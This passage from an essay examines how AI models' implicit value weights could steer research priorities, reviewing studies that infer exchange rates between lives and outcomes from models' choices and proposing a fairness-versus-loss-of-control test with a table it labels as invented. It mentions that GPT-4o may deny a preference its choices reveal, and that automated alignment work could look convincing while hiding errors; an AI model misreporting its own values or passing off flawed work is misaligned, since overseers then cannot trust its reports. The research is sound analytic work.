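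OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, states that "people still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas and results to pursue. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produce. That small fraction supports the claim about priorities less than it seems to, because a recommendation to drop one research programme for another can fit in a sentence, while the code for a minor experiment may run to thousands of lines.

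Even if agents don't choose priorities, they could change them by making some kinds of research easier than others. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. If agents make benchmark experiments much easier but do little to help with interviews of benefit applicants or theories of control, people who want results will have a reason to run more benchmark experiments. OpenAI saw something similar with computing power. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, researchers appear to have moved much of the freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline within a week. The company's leaders may still approve every priority while agents change how much work each alternative takes.

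Ranking research problems is a poor task to automate without checking the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes important tasks with no clear test of success, and that automated work on them could look convincing while containing errors nobody notices. Ranking is such a task, because no benchmark shows that an agent has given discrimination too little weight, though one may show that its training method has failed.

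### What models' choices imply

Researchers can infer weights from a model's choices even if it never states any. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of outcomes and made them answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions. Then they gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and looked for the numbers that best reproduced the choices:

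P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns a difference in value into a probability. Two outcomes with the same average value should each be chosen half the time. The choice becomes more predictable as the gap between the averages grows and less predictable as the values spread out.

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities, such as the number of lives saved in a country, and fitted a curve to each good:

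value of N units = a × ln(N) + b

If two goods have the same *a* but the first's *b* is higher by 0.7*a*, one unit of the first is worth about two of the second. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly.

On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to a million adds more value than going from a million to 8 billion (13.8 against 9.0, in units of *a*). A ranker that extended the curve to 8 billion lives would greatly reduce the weight of each life lost in an extinction. The exchange-rate experiments were not about extinction, so they don't establish that models would do this. They do show why a rate measured on small numbers can't simply be applied to very large ones.

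Mazeika and colleagues also measured how much GPT-4o discounted money over delays of up to five years. The discounting followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and they infer that models like this give considerable weight to future value. But choices about hypothetical payments within five years are weak evidence of how much weight a model would give to people born in 2226.

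The measured exchange rates depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, and found unequal preferences much as Mazeika and colleagues had. When they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. The neutral answer isn't necessarily more accurate, since the model may have been tuned to say that all lives are equal.

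Khan and colleagues also tested five models on survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking for reasons before a rating changed their preferences most between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook. Hiring is very different from weighing extinction risk, but a ranking of present harms against catastrophic risks also depends heavily on attitudes to the long term. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) had earlier found that models' political answers changed with small rewordings and when the models could answer freely.

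A steadier format doesn't remove the problem. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. When models chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. The models then compared each of the seven versions with an unrelated outcome. A consistent model should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones, but on average only 59.5% of these sets of comparisons kept the right order throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1%. The three GPT-5.4 models did better when they could reason before answering, but the larger ones did not reliably do better than the smaller ones.

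The test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, and most of the results did rise overall. The differences between subjects are more worrying for a ranking of AI problems. Among the models that reasoned first, 89% of comparisons about life and species kept the right order, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreement in their training text. If so, of the two values a ranking needs, the value a model assigns to preventing deaths may be fairly stable, while the value it assigns to preventing rights violations changes from one question to the next.

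*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that such contradictions may indicate that one model has several rankings. For instance, one might order problems by deaths and another by unfairness, and the wording might determine which one the model uses. In that case, a single average weight would not describe either ranking.

A fitted ranking may also fail to predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted about 94% of further choices of the same kind, but the paper reports a gap between the fitted values and the models' behaviour. An agent's answers about discrimination and loss of control might therefore be a poor guide to which problem it works on when nobody has asked it to compare the two.

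### A test of fairness against loss of control

No published study seems to have tested how models weigh fairness against loss of control when the probabilities are fixed. Kauk's survey comes closest, but it asked for a probability and a cause, and a weight can't be inferred from a ranking or a probability alone, whether for models or for human funders. Giving models the foundation's choice between the benefit audit and the deception tests would be a suitable experiment.

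1. Describe two projects by their results. One prevents a certain number of wrongful refusals of benefits. The other lowers the chance of an AI disaster that would kill a million people by one in 100,000, which prevents 10 deaths in expectation.
2. State that these probabilities are correct and that the people whom the rejected project would have helped will get no help from anyone else. Otherwise the model may rely on its own estimates or treat the question as a choice between two pieces of good news.
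3. Ask which project to fund, in a new conversation each time, with the projects in both orders.
4. Repeat this with different numbers of refusals, from 100 to 100,000, say, and find the weight that best explains the choices.

If *N* is the number of refusals prevented, *D* the expected number of deaths prevented and *w* the number of refusals that count as much as one death, a simple model of the choices is:

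P(audit chosen) = 1 / (1 + (*wD*/*N*)<sup>k</sup>)

*k* measures how sharply the choices change near the break-even point. When *N* equals *wD*, the system chooses each project half the time, so dividing that number of refusals by 10 gives the weight. The experimenters should leave some choices out of the fit and check whether the formula predicts them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* similarly infers from a model's choices what it would pay for something.

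The next step is to repeat everything with changes that shouldn't matter. These results are invented.

| Version of the question | Refusals at which choices split evenly | Refusals per death |
|---|---|---|
| Results only, without names for the projects | 3,000 | 300 |
| The same, with the projects labelled "AI fairness" and "loss of control" | 900 | 90 |
| The same results without labels, in another model | 2,500 | 250 |
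| Ten deaths prevented for certain, without labels | 12,000 | 1,200 |

The foundation's audit prevents 1,800 refusals in expectation. Both models would fund the deception tests if the projects had no labels, but the first model would fund the audit once labels were added. The foundation would learn that the projects' names had decided its ranking. In the last row, a death prevented for certain counts four times as much as one prevented in expectation by a project with a small chance of success, so part of the low weight on loss of control comes from an attitude to small chances rather than the value of a life.

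Replacing the AI disaster with an equally likely and deadly asteroid would be a useful check on models, as it is on human funders. Another version should allow the answer "no preference". If a model gave that answer for every number of refusals between 500 and 20,000, its weight should be reported as a range from 50 to 2,000, which includes the foundation's break-even of 180.

The test is small enough to repeat whenever developers release new models. Combining eight numbers of refusals, two orders, five wordings and 20 repetitions gives 1,600 questions per model, and Kauk sent 3,330 on a single day. The experimenters could also test whether the weights affect behaviour by asking each model to divide a research budget or recommend one of two full grant proposals, without mentioning the comparison, and checking whether the fitted weight predicts the result.

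### Why agreement between models would not be enough

If 241 models took this test and nearly all gave a weight close to 300, their agreement would be weaker evidence for 300 than the same agreement among people who make independent mistakes. Averaging people's answers usually gets closer to the truth when their mistakes are independent, but models share much of their training text, and developers tune them in similar ways. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have values more similar to each other's, and they suggest overlapping training text as the reason. In Kauk's survey, AI researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models' answers, and newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did.

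Shared errors remove most of the benefit of asking many models. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, then 241 models are about as informative as two independent ones, and adding a thousand more would hardly help. If all the models learned the figure from one widely copied article, asking them all would be no more informative than reading the article.

Even fully independent judges would not solve the problem, because averaging helps when judges are estimating something that has a right answer, such as how many applicants the benefit software wrongly refuses. How many refusals are as bad as a death is a value choice, so agreement among models shows only that their answers are alike. Developers can also change those answers. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were based on American census data,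 and report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in new situations. A citizens' assembly may be a fairer source of weights than the text a developer happened to collect, but someone still had to choose the assembly, its country and the simulation.

The foundation can avoid inheriting weights this way by stating its own in the request. For example, it could specify that one death counts as much as 300 wrongful refusals and ask for the probabilities, the sizes of the harms and the arithmetic separately. Its staff could then check each estimate and see how the ranking changes if one death counts as much as 100 or 1,000 refusals instead.
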